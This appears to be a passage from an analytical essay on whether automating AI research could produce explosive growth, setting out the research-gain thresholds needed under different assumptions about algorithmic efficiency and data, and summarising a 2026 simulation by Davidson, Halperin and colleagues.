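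The 9% is an average, and recent models probably add more per point than earlier ones did. The 15% is just as uncertain, partly because the calculation doesn't count data as an input to research effort, even though better data is one reason measured efficiency has tripled each year. If data stopped improving, the same research effort would produce less progress and the threshold would rise.

The table shows the threshold recalculated under different assumptions. Research effort still triples each year in every case, and "half" means half on a logarithmic scale. The tenfold figure is Anson Ho's estimate, which covers all stages of training.

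| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|
| 3 times, all of which can continue | 15% |
| 3 times, half of it from gains in data that stop | 31% |
| 10 times, all of which can continue | 7% |
| 10 times, half of it from gains in data that stop | 15% |

With tenfold growth, the estimated gain of 9% would already exceed the threshold, unless much of that growth came from data improvements that can't continue. The answer could therefore depend on how much past progress came from data and whether AI can produce similar gains without people. Davidson expects better data to become harder to make, but not impossible, which would put the threshold somewhere between the paired rows.

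In a simple simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. Making expert data can be seen as one of those tasks. The outcome would then depend on how quickly AI takes over the experts' work, including the judgements that are hardest to check, rather than on how much of it people still do when AI first matches human researchers. The simulation also lets higher economic output pay for more research, so it can't show whether a company could produce such growth with software alone.
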